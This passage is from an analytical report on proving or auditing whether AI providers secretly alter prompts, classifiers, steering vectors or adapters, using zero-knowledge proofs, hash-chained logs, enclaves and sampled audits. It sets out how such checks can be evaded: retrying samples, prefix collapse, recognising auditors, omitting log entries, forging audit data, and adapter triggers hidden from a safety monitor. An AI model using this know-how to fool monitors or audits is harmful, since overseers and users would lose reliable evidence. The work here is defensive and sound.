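In an alternative mode, the client supplies the randomness after the provider has committed to the answer. This prevents the provider from searching for a convenient sample, so 153 checks are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee. The paper's fastest complete result uses this mode. It took 450 seconds of GPU time to prove a short response by Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, or 570 seconds including preparation. That is about 103 times as long as generating the response.

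The proof is 8 MiB, and a processor takes about 10.8 seconds to check it. The paper's abstract also gives a time of 10.1 milliseconds for a proof of the same size, but that figure comes from a tiny test calculation whose proof was padded to 8 MiB. The fast checking program can't yet handle a full reply.

In an earlier run, the proof covered an 11-token system prompt, a 15-token question, 116 tokens of hidden reasoning and a 10-token answer, while revealing only the question and the answer. It took more than an hour on a consumer GPU. The published proof for the 4-billion-parameter model used only six checks, so it shows that the software works at that size but gives little protection.

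Changing a prompt is also slow at present, because in the first version the provider must repeat a one-time setup proof, which took an hour for Qwen3-0.6B. In principle, it only has to renew the part of the commitment that holds the prompts and keys. A provider that wanted to add a reminder against a new attack within minutes would have to start using the reminder before it could prove that it was doing so.

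### What the random checks can miss

The commitment protects the prompt more firmly than it protects the computation. Every proof checks the whole hidden prompt against the model_id, so swapping in a harsher prompt fails regardless of which samples are drawn. In a test of 13 kinds of cheating, the checking program rejected proofs that used an altered system prompt, a compressed copy of the model, or a model with layers missing.

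The guarantee covers changes to the computation or the tokens only once they reach a threshold. At the default settings, a provider can skip or alter just under half of the computation, or substitute just under half of the generated tokens, and still satisfy the statement that the system is designed to prove. The checks may catch these smaller changes, but they aren't guaranteed to. The paper's default settings are meant to catch a company that saves money by running a cheaper model, which usually makes most of the computation wrong.

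A hidden intervention can be much smaller. Suppose the provider changes one word in a 1,000-token answer, so that the teacher reads "metal" where the model wrote "glass". With 105 checks on the tokens, the chance of catching this is 1 − 0.999<sup>105</sup>, or about 10%. *FlashProve-Next* explicitly excludes such small changes from its aims because they save the provider no computing.

A steering vector could escape detection for the same reason. Adding one at a single layer makes the record wrong at that layer and, under the paper's accounting, in a few neighbouring steps. If these errors made up 5% of the computation, 105 checks would catch them 99.5% of the time on the first attempt. But a provider that could retry would need only about 200 attempts on average to find a sample that missed them, and each attempt requires little more than a new salt and a hash. Lowering the threshold to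 10% would take 2,073 checks and about 6.6 times the proving work, and a 5% intervention would still fall below it. Using randomness from the client would help far more, because the provider would get only one attempt.

A provider could also leave the prompt in place but keep it from affecting the model's output. The paper describes a trick called prefix collapse, in which the provider sets the model's internal values for the earlier text to zero from some layer upwards. With an 80-layer model, this could remove up to 92% of the work on that text while only about 4% of the computation counted as wrong. The paper leaves the trick out of scope as too exotic, because it involves computation whose only purpose is to pass the proof system's checks. It doesn't measure how the trick affects answer quality. A provider that wanted a safety prompt on record but not in effect might still use it.

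The system also doesn't fully prevent the provider from generating a hundred answers and sending the worst. The random choice of tokens depends on the committed key, a number from the client and a number from the server. The provider can try many server numbers before it starts replying, which the paper lists as something the system doesn't prevent.

### Text added only when a classifier fires

The model_id fixes an injection rule, but what a proof can show about a conditional reminder depends on the condition. If the rule adds a reminder once a conversation passes a certain length, the proof can show that the provider added the text exactly when the rule required it, because the length can be computed from the conversation.

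The teacher's chemistry reminder is different because it depends on another model's verdict, and version 1 of *FlashProve-Next* leaves out external classifiers. The natural approach is to treat the verdict like the result of a web search that the provider runs during an answer. The provider fixes the result before the model continues, and the proof shows that the model received it, but not that it is true. The teacher would then know that any injected text was one of the committed reminders, in its permitted place, but not that a classifier had triggered it. The provider could feed in the verdict "chemistry" for every customer on the free plan, and all the proofs would still be valid.

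Refusals have the same weakness. The system accepts an empty answer if a public code marks the request as blocked by an external classifier before the main model ran, but the proof doesn't show that the classifier blocked it.

The paper suggests covering other models by giving each its own model_id. For a reminder, the provider would then need two linked proofs. One would show that the registered classifier returned a certain verdict on the teacher's request. The other would show that the injection rule, given that verdict, produced the input that reached the main model. Both would refer to the same salted commitment to the verdict, so the provider couldn't use "none" in one and "chemistry" in the other. The commitment would also hide the verdict from outsiders.

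### Proving only the classifier

The teacher may care more about whether a chemistry safeguard fired than about how the model computed its answer. The provider can prove that the safeguard fired without also proving how the answer was computed. This takes much less computation, because a classifier is usually far smaller than the main model and only has to read the request.

The statement to prove is that some registered classifier in category *c* scored this request above its threshold. The teacher knows her request *x*, the category *c* and the root *G* of the registry entries in force at the time. The provider keeps secret the classifier's weights *w*, its threshold τ, the salt *r* and the registry entry *E*. It proves that these satisfy three conditions:

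- *E* = *H*(*r* ‖ *c* ‖ τ ‖ *w*), so the entry fixes the category, the threshold and the weights together
- *E* is a leaf of the hash tree with root *G*, so the provider registered it beforehand
- *S*(*w*, *x*) ≥ τ, where *S* is the program that computes the score

She learns that the classifier fired but nothing about the score, so the proof gives an attacker no more information than a visible flag does. Because the statement uses the word "some", the provider could prove it with whichever classifier fired if the policy set named several for a category. This is another reason for the policy set to name only one classifier per category.

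Proving the first condition literally would take a lot of computation, because the prover would have to hash every weight inside the proof. An early design of *FlashProve-Next* did this for the weights it used, and a partial count came to 10.9 billion values for a 0.6-billion-parameter model. A reusable commitment to the weights and a simpler rule for choosing tokens reduced the same count to 0.7 billion. A classifier proof should also use a reusable commitment.

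No published system proves exactly this statement, but results for language models allow a rough estimate. FlashProve handles 111 tokens a second with 16.15 billion parameters in use, or about 1.8 trillion parameter-tokens a second. A one-billion-parameter classifier reading a 1,000-token request needs one trillion parameter-tokens, which would take about 0.6 seconds on an H100 at that rate. The same calculation from Solberg's figures for Qwen2.5-32B gives 0.7 seconds, though without zero knowledge. His system has a lower rate on a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. That rate implies about 7 seconds for the classifier, or about half a cent at the GPU price he assumes.

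Older or more general software would take much longer. At the speed Gailly and colleagues report for GPT-2, which is smaller than this classifier, 1,000 tokens would take nearly six minutes on a single prover. *FlashProve-Next* took 450 seconds for its 0.6-billion-parameter model. A few seconds per request therefore seems achievable, but it would require building a system for this purpose.

The integer version is less of a compromise for the classifier than for the main model, because customers pay for the main model's exact quality, whereas the classifier is the provider's own tool. The provider can register the integer version, tune its threshold and run it in production, so the proof covers exactly the classifier that runs.

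Proving every verdict would still nearly double the provider's total computing if the classifier uses 1% as much as the answer and proofs have an overhead of 70 to 95 times. But an integer classifier always gives the same score for the same input, so the provider can wait to prove a verdict until someone complains, then use the teacher's own copy of her request. The provider would have to keep old classifiers, and the teacher would have to keep any attached files, since those also affect the score.

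Proving that no classifier fired takes more computation than proving that one did, because the provider has to show that every registered classifier scored below its threshold. With five categories, it must prove five classifier runs. To also hide whether any classifier fired, it must prove all five runs every time and put the result in a commitment.

Proving only the safeguard's own computation is also not enough for some safeguards. A probe that reads the main model's internal activity is tiny, but to prove its score, the provider must also prove all the layers that produced that activity. For a model like Llama 4 Maverick, proving a full pass over 1,000 tokens takes about 9 seconds of GPU time at FlashProve's rate, so a probe that reads activity halfway through the layers would need perhaps 4 or 5 seconds. Very large closed models would take longer.

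A classifier proof also covers only the classifier's verdict, so the provider could prove that the chemistry classifier fired and then inject a text about something else. To connect the verdict to the injected text, the provider would need the second, much larger proof about the main model, or evidence that takes less computation, such as hardware attestation.

### Secret adapters and steering vectors

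A provider may be willing to prove something about a secret intervention without proving each use of it. Dahlem and Vieira (2026) do this for weight adapters in *ServeGuard*. In their setting, a company publishes an adapter for an open model and wants to show customers that it contains no backdoor of a certain kind, without revealing how the adapter reads its input.

Many safety monitors read only part of a model's internal activity. If an activation has three numbers and a monitor reads only the first two, an adapter could use the third as a secret trigger undetected. In GPT-2, one such monitor does not read 640 of the 768 dimensions. Dahlem and Vieira found that honest adapters also use those dimensions heavily, so activity there doesn't identify the malicious ones.

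The publisher must build an adapter that cannot read any component of an activation that the monitor can't read. Of the two matrices that make up an adapter, *A* selects what to read from the activation and *B* determines what to write. Let *K* be the public matrix that describes what the monitor reads. The publisher constructs *A* = *FK* for some secret matrix *F*. If an activation contains a component *d* that the monitor can't read, then *Kd* = 0, so *Ad* = *FKd* = 0 and the adapter can't read *d* either.

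The publisher proves the equation *A* = *FK* in zero knowledge. The proof takes 6.4 to 48 seconds to make and at most 347 milliseconds to check, and it is about 6 kilobytes long. It requires much less computation than proving a whole answer because it covers one linear equation about a small matrix, and the publisher makes it once per adapter. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, adapters with this restriction kept 98 to 99% of their usefulness.

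The teacher's provider could use the same idea for an adapter that makes answers about chemistry more cautious. It could prove that the adapter is triggered only by features an agreed monitor can see. This would rule out one way of hiding a trigger, but the adapter could still respond unnoticed to a visible feature, such as a political topic, if nobody watched the monitor's output.

For a steering vector, the property to prove is the direction in which it pushes the model. The vector adds the same values whenever the provider switches it on, whatever the input, so any trigger is in the rule that controls the switch. The provider could prove that its secret vector *v* equals *Ug*, where the columns of *U* are directions that an auditor has approved and *g* is a secret list of amounts, and that the vector's length is below a public limit. Dahlem and Vieira don't attempt this, but the equation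 is of the same simple kind as theirs and smaller, so the proof would probably take a similar amount of computation or less.

What outsiders could learn from such a proof would be limited by what they know about *U*. With an open model, they could add each direction themselves and see whether it makes the answers more cautious or merely worse. They would have to rely on the auditor if the model were closed. *ServeGuard* also depends on an open model, because the customer computes the matrix *K* from the public weights. If the provider supplied *K*, it would also have to prove that *K* came from its committed model.

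Dahlem and Vieira reveal *B* to the customer, which a provider might not want to do. Their certificate also covers only the part of attention that determines what information a layer takes in. The certificate applies to the adapter file, so the customer's software can check that the adapter matches it when loading, but the scheme doesn't protect against a dishonest server. When the provider owns the server, the teacher would have a proof about an adapter but no evidence that the server was using it.

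To prove that it used the intervention, the provider has to include it in the equations for the whole model. This adds almost no work, since a steering vector needs only a few thousand additions per token, compared with the model's billions of multiplications, and an adapter needs only two thin matrices. *FlashProve-Next* already hides which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token, so a committed model could in principle include an optional adapter and hide whether it was active. The provider would still have to prove the main model's answer, and sampled checks might still miss a small intervention.

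### What proofs can leak

A zero-knowledge proof hides the secret values inside it, but an attacker can still observe the proof's size, when it arrives and whether it arrives at all. If a provider took longer to produce proofs when a reminder was present, the delay would reveal the reminder. *FlashProve-Next* therefore pads every proof for a given class of model to the same size and releases it at a fixed deadline, even if it is ready earlier. It also keeps the number of checks constant.

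Failed proofs are harder to hide. Suppose rounding errors make a proof fail for one in 1,000 ordinary answers, but for one in 100 when the provider has injected a reminder. An attacker who sent 500 similar requests would expect about five failures with the reminder and at most one without it. The paper shows that even one failure in a million answers gives an attacker a real advantage after about a million requests. A provider can't solve this by announcing an outage whenever a proof fails, because the announcement reveals the same information.

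The system allows for every rounding error that correctly configured hardware can make, so an honest proof never fails for numerical reasons. This requires unusual care with settings. With a default option in PyTorch, a common program for running models, 2,268 of 3,024 tested results in two parts of Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the permitted error, some by a factor of 31. Correcting this and using more precise final scores slowed the model by 1 to 3%.

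The random masks can also fail if the provider uses one mask for two proofs, because an attacker can subtract one proof from the other and cancel out the mask. Restoring a server from a backup could cause this by accident, so the software must erase each mask after use and never save it. FlashProve also limits how often the provider can use a commitment to its weights. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million passages at 24 passages per batch. A popular service would reach that quickly and have to commit again.

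The main theorem in *FlashProve-Next* applies to the design that took more than an hour. The full zero-knowledge argument for the fastest version, which took 450 seconds, is still incomplete, so a provider with valuable prompts would have good reason to wait for it.

The theorem also takes as given everything the API already returns, including token counts and the timing of the reply. If the input token count includes an 80-token reminder, the teacher can detect it by counting her own tokens, even if the proof hides the text. If the count leaves the reminder out, the proof's size could still reveal it. For long conversations, the paper proposes sizing each proof to the next power of two above the conversation's length. A reminder that took the total from 4,060 tokens to 4,140 would cross the boundary at 4,096 and require a larger proof. The provider could prevent this by reserving space for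 its longest reminder in every proof, including proofs of answers with no reminder.

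## What can logs and sampled audits catch?

A provider that can't practically prove every answer can record them all and let an outsider check a few of the records, as tax offices do with tax returns. If the provider can't predict which records the outsider will pick, it has a reason to handle all of them honestly. How well this works depends mostly on how often the provider intervenes, because rare interventions seldom turn up in a random sample.

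### A log the provider can't quietly rewrite

A tamper-evident log is a list of records built so that later changes show. When the chemistry teacher asks about nitric acid, her provider would add an entry containing:

- its number in the list and the time
- salted hashes of her request and the answer, as in her receipt
- a commitment to the reminder, or to the word "none"
- a commitment to the model's complete input, the random seed, and any steering vector or adapter
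- the number of the policy set in force

The provider links the entries in a hash chain, as AEX does with the chunks of a streamed answer, and sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour. If the provider edits entry 5,000 a month later, the chain no longer matches the hashes the auditor holds. The provider can still rewrite, without detection, any entries added since it last sent a hash. A hash tree like the one in a policy registry gives the same protection.

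The auditor holds only hashes, so she learns nothing about anyone's conversation. The provider keeps the plaintext. For a proper check, it has to keep whole conversations as well as reminders and salts, because someone has to rerun the model to see whether it gives the same answer. Text takes little space, and a billion conversations of 1,000 tokens come to roughly four terabytes. Customers who pay for a promise that the provider stores nothing may object to keeping conversations more than the provider does.

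The chain shows that nobody altered an entry after the auditor received the hash, but not that the entry was true. If the provider steered the teacher's answer and wrote "none", the log holds a permanent false entry. The provider could also answer her without writing an entry, and the remaining entries would still link up.

A false entry still commits the provider to one account. If an auditor opens the entry, reruns the model and gets a different answer, the entry is evidence of the discrepancy, and the provider can't replace it with a more plausible one.

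### How many records to open

Suppose a fraction *f* of the answers recorded as untouched were in fact changed, and an auditor opens *n* of those records at random. If opening a record always exposes a change, her chance of finding at least one follows the same formula as *FlashProve-Next*'s sampled checks, 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To make that chance 95%, she needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*)

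This gives 299 openings for *f* = 1% and 9,985 for *f* = 0.03%, Anthropic's estimate for Fable 5's silent safeguard. Dividing three by *f* closely approximates both numbers.

In practice, a check may miss a changed answer. Rounding can make a rerun differ slightly from the original, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and a mild intervention can cause differences just as small. The last column of the table shows the results if she recognises only one changed answer in 20.

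| Share of answers changed | Openings if every check works | Openings if one check in 20 works |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 29 | about 600 |
| 1% | 299 | about 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 60,000 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 | about 200,000 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | about 6 million |

These sample sizes barely depend on the size of the service, so auditing a billion answers takes about as much work as auditing a million. After 299 clean openings, the auditor can be fairly confident that the provider changed fewer than 1% of the answers. But on a service with a billion answers a day, the provider could still have changed millions of them.

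### Suspected subjects and single users

An auditor who has some idea where to look needs far fewer openings. Anthropic expected the silent safeguard to affect 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent 1% of all requests (an invented figure), the safeguard would have affected 3% of their traffic, and 99 openings from their records would have been enough instead of 9,985.

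The auditor can find such groups through complaints or by asking for records on a particular subject. She should name the subject only after the provider has sent the hashes, so that the provider can't behave well on that subject just for the audit. She should also reserve part of her budget for opening records at random, since her suspicion may be wrong.

An intervention aimed at one person is the hardest to catch. Suppose a provider weakens every answer it gives to a certain journalist, who sends 20 requests a day to a service that handles a billion daily. An auditor who opens 10,000 random records a day has a 0.02% chance each day of seeing one of hers, or about 7% over a year.

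The journalist would do far better with her own receipts, though she would need some reason to start checking them. If the provider changed a tenth of her answers, opening 29 receipts would give her a 95% chance of finding a changed answer. But if it changed a single answer out of 1,000, perhaps the one that mattered, she would have to open 950 for the same chance.

### IMMACULATE

*IMMACULATE*, published in February 2026, applies this arithmetic to providers that advertise one model and run a cheaper one. The auditor poses as a customer and demands a proof only after the answer arrives. Because of rounding, the proof can't require the model to reproduce its numbers exactly.

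The provider starts by publishing a hash of its model at full precision. While answering, it records the scores that the running model assigns to possible next tokens, and commits to them. If the auditor asks, it must prove that the answer and the token count follow from those scores. It must also run the full-precision model over the same answer, forcing it to pick the same tokens, and report how far the two sets of probabilities differ at each step. One measure is the total variation distance,

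½ Σ |*p*<sub>*i*</sub> − *q*<sub>*i*</sub>|

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> and *q*<sub>*i*</sub> are the probabilities that the two models give to token *i*. It is 0 when they agree completely and 1 when they have nothing in common.

The auditor flags an answer if the distance exceeds 0.1 at too many of its steps. With an honest copy of LLaMA3-70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps. That share rose to 1.7% when the researchers stored the model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, and to 11% when they substituted a model with 8 billion parameters.

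This test caught 42 to 99% of answers from a substituted model, but only 1.3 to 10.3% of answers from a compressed one. A low detection rate is enough when the provider cheats often. If the provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects 1% of those, auditing about 3,000 answers gives a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

In the paper's example, the auditor checks 3,000 answers a day and allows up to three flags before failing the provider. An honest provider has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of failing on a given day. A provider that cheats on a tenth of requests has at least a 30% chance, even if each audited request has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of exposing it. At 30% a day, its chance of passing 30 days in a row is about 1 in 44,000. These figures assume fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 honest answers, a rate the researchers had to extrapolate from a few thousand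 requests that produced no false alarms.

Recording the scores reduced the service's output by 0.3 to 1%. A proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer, but the provider would need one for fewer than one request in 100,000. The auditor sends only her own questions, so she never sees another user's conversation. The paper presents the method as working without trusted hardware, but the prototype used an Intel TDX enclave to produce the proofs. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the enclave but would require more computation.

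*IMMACULATE* would catch hidden interventions much less reliably. It assumes that a provider cheats on at least 10% of requests, to save or make money. Suppose instead that a provider steers 0.03% of its answers and the test recognises 5% of those. The auditor would need about 200,000 audits, which would take more than two months at 3,000 a day. She could then expect three correct flags and up to two false ones, a poor basis for accusing anyone. The proof also runs the full-precision model on the auditor's request alone, so a provider with an ordinary system prompt would first have to commit to that prompt and include it in the proof.

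### Checking real conversations without reading them

Opening the records of real users catches more than posing as one, but it could expose what they wrote. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a way around this. The working paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and deals with a harder problem, an AI treaty between rival states. It works as follows:

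1. Simple devices called network taps sit on the cables leading to the AI servers. They hash all the traffic and sign the hashes.
2. The verifier receives only the signed hashes. The owner of the servers keeps the traffic.
3. At any later time, the verifier picks hashes at random.
4. The owner feeds the matching traffic into an isolated group of computers inside its own building.
5. At least three computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, check the traffic against the hashes, rerun the model and compare results.
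6. If they agree, they release a minimal result, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

Conversations never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The taps also help detect missing entries, because they record everything that passes and are outside the owner's control. If the teacher's provider added its reminder before the request reached the AI servers, the reminder would pass the tap, and an entry of "none" would contradict the recorded traffic. A steering vector applied inside the servers wouldn't cross the cable, but rerunning the declared model without it would probably produce a different answer.

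Under Cankaya's rules, an owner that can't produce the traffic behind a hash fails the challenge. A rerun that doesn't match the record is harder to judge, since the cause could be a false record or a hardware fault. If the verifier accepts malfunction as an excuse too easily, cheaters will always claim it, but if she never accepts it, honest owners with faulty hardware will fail. Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

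Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft partly to find its mistakes. The system requires guards, inspections and separately made computers, which no chatbot company is likely to accept. A company could still let an outsider hold the hashes and pick the records, and then open those records somewhere neither side can cheat. It would have to keep conversations for longer. Cankaya sees an advantage in being able to re-examine old records with better software, but a provider that deletes them after 30 days cannot do this.

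Rerunning the model shows whether the provider used a certain reminder, but checking whether the label "chemistry" fits requires reading the reminder. In a design called an auditor in a box, an open language model reads it inside a trusted execution environment. The provider and the auditor first sign a plan that fixes the model, the questions and the permitted output, and attestation shows that the environment is running that plan. The provider then supplies the records. A short program releases only the verdict, for example "no" to the question "Does this reminder contain any instruction unrelated to chemical safety?"

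*Agentic Witnessing* proposes a version for companies with private data, in which the outsider may ask a limited number of true-or-false questions. It justifies using a language model by arguing that zero-knowledge proofs work well for exact mathematical conditions but poorly for questions of meaning. The limit on questions protects users as well as the company, because 20 true-or-false answers can reveal at most 20 bits of information, whatever the records contain.

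Since the model in the box is open, the provider can download a copy and test reminders on it. The provider might find a phrase that makes the model approve a political instruction hidden in a chemistry reminder. Choosing the model at random from several after the provider has committed to the reminder makes this harder, because the same phrase would have to work on all of them.

Ordinary mistakes could be a bigger nuisance. If the model wrongly flags 1% of honest records, opening 10,000 records will produce about 100 false flags, along with about three real cases if the true rate is 0.03%. A human auditor bound to secrecy would have to read those 103 records, which is still much better for privacy than reading all 10,000. If the provider owns the hardware, everyone else has to trust that it hasn't forged the attestation.

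An auditor can also use secure hardware to test a secret classifier. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), both sides load the model, the test questions and the scoring code into an enclave, which signs the result for a public registry. A prototype on AWS Nitro cost 2.2 times as much as running the same test on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU. Either increase would be affordable for a small classifier tested once a month.

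### Tests that need no cooperation

A black-box test looks only at what the service returns, so anyone with an account can run one. Willison's two-word test for GPT-5's hidden date is an example. Cai and colleagues showed that a provider can evade statistical tests of this kind by substituting only some of its answers. *IMMACULATE* adds that such tests typically need many queries and miss anything that leaves the text unchanged, such as an inflated token count.

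Rare changes are a much greater problem for these tests than for log openings. Suppose an evaluator compares a service with an unrestricted copy of its model on coding tasks. The copy solves a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of them and the service a smaller share *p*<sub>2</sub>. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of tasks she must give each one is

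*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

Mythos 5 scores 88% on Terminal-Bench and Fable 5 scores 84.3%, a gap that the evaluator needs about 1,360 tasks to detect. If the intervention that causes this drop applies to only one task in ten, the average gap shrinks to 0.37 points and she needs about 123,000 tasks. If it applies to 0.03% of tasks, she needs more than 13 billion. Detecting a change that is ten times rarer takes about 100 times as many tasks but only ten times as many log openings. This is because an opened record shows directly whether that answer changed, while the evaluator has to detect a slightly lower average among ordinary failures.

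Black-box tests are more useful to someone who suspects that the provider has singled her out. The journalist could send the same 100 requests from her own account and from a friend's, then ask people to pick the better answer in each pair without knowing which account it came from. If the provider treated both accounts alike, the friend's answers would win at least 65 of the 100 comparisons in fewer than one in 500 such experiments. A result like that would show that the accounts get different treatment, but the cause might be a saved preference or a cheaper subscription.

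### Logging and audit duties in December 2026

No law or pledge described here yet requires the teacher's provider to log its reminders or open the log to an outsider.

The EU's AI Act comes closest on logging. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace problems. A regulation signed on 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed this duty until 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot usually falls into neither group.

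Even when Article 12 applies, its text, as given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, doesn't require hash chains or mention injected text. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper finds this inadequate because many failures come from how people and AI systems divide and supervise work. These logs are also inadequate for the teacher if "input" means only what she typed.

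The July regulation also gives the EU's AI Office powers over systems whose provider built the underlying general-purpose model, which covers the main chatbots. The office can inspect premises, appoint independent auditors, and order a company to explain its system and keep relevant data. It can use these powers only to enforce the AI Act, so it couldn't punish a company for an undisclosed reminder unless the reminder breached a duty in the Act.

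On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under another law, the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that its search function must now undergo risk assessments and independent audits. OpenAI has until the end of December to comply, according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. The audits could cover hidden rules that affect search results, but probably not an ordinary conversation about nitric acid.

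Six companies signed a White House accord in September and have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledge is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish. The planned controls address a different danger from hidden interventions. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways".

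Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory. Its law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits will check whether the largest developers follow their own published plans for preventing catastrophes, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). A company that never promised to disclose its reminders can't fail an audit for keeping them hidden. New York passed a similar requirement but dropped it after heavy lobbying.

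### How a provider could game logs and audits

The easiest way for a provider to cheat is to leave the entries that matter out of the log. The teacher's software can detect this by checking that the log contains the entry her receipt points to. Even if users' software checks only a random 1% of receipts, a provider that omits 299 entries has a 95% chance of getting caught. But the provider might omit entries only for people who use its own app, which it could program never to check. For paying API customers, an auditor can also compare the number of tokens in the log with the number on the invoices.

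A provider can also write an entry and later say that it lost the plaintext. If auditors skip those records and pick others, a provider could hide anything embarrassing by falsely claiming to have lost it. It is safer to count missing records as failures and allow a very small number for genuine accidents.

A provider may recognise an auditor who poses as a customer, perhaps because her account is new, her questions are unusually tidy, or her payment card belongs to an auditing firm. If the provider spots 90% of her requests and behaves perfectly on those, only a tenth of her sample counts, so she needs about 2,990 requests to get the assurance that 299 unrecognised ones would give. *IMMACULATE* assumes that the provider can't tell audit requests from ordinary ones. An auditor can avoid the problem by opening past records of ordinary users, because the provider answered those requests before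 anyone knew which records she would pick. She could also ask volunteers to hand over their receipts.

An auditor may have a reason to overlook problems, since reporting too many could lose her the contract. The companies in the White House accord hire their own auditors, and in Illinois the developer hires one each year, according to DLA Piper (2026). The EU's July regulation handles this better for certain high-risk systems. The company still pays the inspectors, but the Commission assigns them the work and can take it away if they do it badly.

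A second auditor could recheck some of the records that the first one passed. If the first had ignored problems in a tenth of them, 29 rechecks would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

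## How can a provider mislead users with valid proofs?

A provider that avoids every trick described so far, with complete logs, sound hardware and honest auditors, can still mislead the chemistry teacher, because a proof establishes only the exact statement it proves and she may take that statement to mean more than it does. Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes attaching proofs to the actions of AI agents, but warns that such a certificate doesn't show that the formal specification is the right one. *ShannonProver* (2026), which presents software for automating cryptographic proofs, warns that users may read an accepted proof as an unconditional guarantee about a deployed system.

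### Passing an audit without having the property

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on audits in which a company proves in zero knowledge that its model is accurate or fair. Its example is an insurer that uses a secret model to approve or deny claims. The auditor gives the insurer a set of test cases. The insurer commits to its model and proves that the committed model gets, say, 95% of those cases right. The auditor never sees the model, and the commitment stops the insurer from swapping it later.

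The weakness is that the insurer sees the test cases before it commits. If it wants to deny nearly every claim, it can forge its training data:

1. It includes every test case with the correct answer.
2. For each test case, it adds near-copies with one detail slightly changed, such as the claimant's age, and marks them all "deny".
3. It trains an ordinary decision tree, a model that reaches its verdict through a series of yes-or-no questions, on the result.

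The tree gets every test case right but denies any claim that isn't nearly identical to a test case. The insurer did train the tree correctly, so it can also provide a valid proof of that.

Luck and colleagues tested a version that aimed for wrong answers instead of denials, and showed that a model could pass with over 99% accuracy on the audit data but score under 30% on fresh data from the same population. Another version showed almost no gap between the sexes on the audit data and close to the largest possible gap on fresh data. The company can hide the forgery from an auditor who compares the training data with the test data by adding more copies of the test cases until the averages match. In one set of trials, two standard statistical tests caught none of the forged datasets.

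The attack works best on decision trees, and the researchers prove that it succeeds on them. A neural network they attacked averaged 88.82% on audit data and 69.83% on fresh data. Safety classifiers are usually neural networks, so this smaller gap is probably the better guide for hidden interventions, although the researchers call their neural network evidence preliminary.

They also examined nine published audit schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, three of them because their designers suggest using public test data. The cryptography in these schemes isn't broken, but it proves only that a committed model does well on one particular dataset, and most people would want to know more than that.

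The repair is to change the order. The company commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh test cases at random, and the company proves how the model does on those. If the auditor draws *n* cases, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by δ or more is at most

2*e*<sup>−2*n*δ²</sup>

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.02, this is about 0.0007. An auditor who wants an error rate of at most 5% would pass any model with a measured rate of up to 7%, and could then be confident that the true rate is at most 9%.

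The auditor can use each set of test cases only once, because the company sees them during the proof. She can avoid this limit by hiding the cases with further cryptography, or by checking users' real requests continuously. Fresh test cases also don't work for every certificate. Some companies prove that they trained a model with enough random noise to hide any one person's record. A company can undo that protection by copying a person's record many times before training, and fresh test cases wouldn't reveal the copies.

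### Certifying a secret bioweapons classifier

Suppose the teacher's provider advertises a certificate that its secret classifier "detects only bioweapons requests". Biologists would think the classifier doesn't flag their ordinary work, and everyone else would assume it has no other purpose.

If the auditor tests the classifier on a public collection of questions, the provider can train it to classify those correctly and still flag something else in live traffic, such as questions about a lawsuit against the company. Fresh questions would prevent memorising, but they might still miss a rare target. If questions about the lawsuit made up 0.03% of traffic, the share Anthropic estimated for Fable 5's silent safeguard, a sample of 10,000 fresh requests would include about three. If the classifier also flagged 0.1% of harmless requests by mistake, the auditor would see about ten mistaken flags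 and three deliberate ones. The error rate would be 0.13% instead of 0.10%, a difference too small to detect in a test with a margin of two percentage points. Somebody would have to read the 13 flagged requests and notice that three concern the same lawsuit.

Accuracy is also a poor measure to certify when the target is rare. Suppose one request in a million seeks help with a bioweapon. A classifier that flags nothing is 99.9999% accurate. One that catches every such request and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest is 99.9% accurate, yet about 1,000 of every 1,001 requests it flags are harmless. Both would qualify for a certificate of "over 99% accuracy". The certificate should instead give the share of dangerous requests the classifier catches and the share of harmless ones it flags.

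Even those figures depend on who decides what counts as a bioweapons request. A provider that labels the test questions itself could count questions about vaccine research, or criticism of its own biosecurity record, as bioweapons requests. A classifier that flagged the same questions would score perfectly, and the proof would be valid even though nobody else would accept the labels.

### Running a classifier without enforcing its policy

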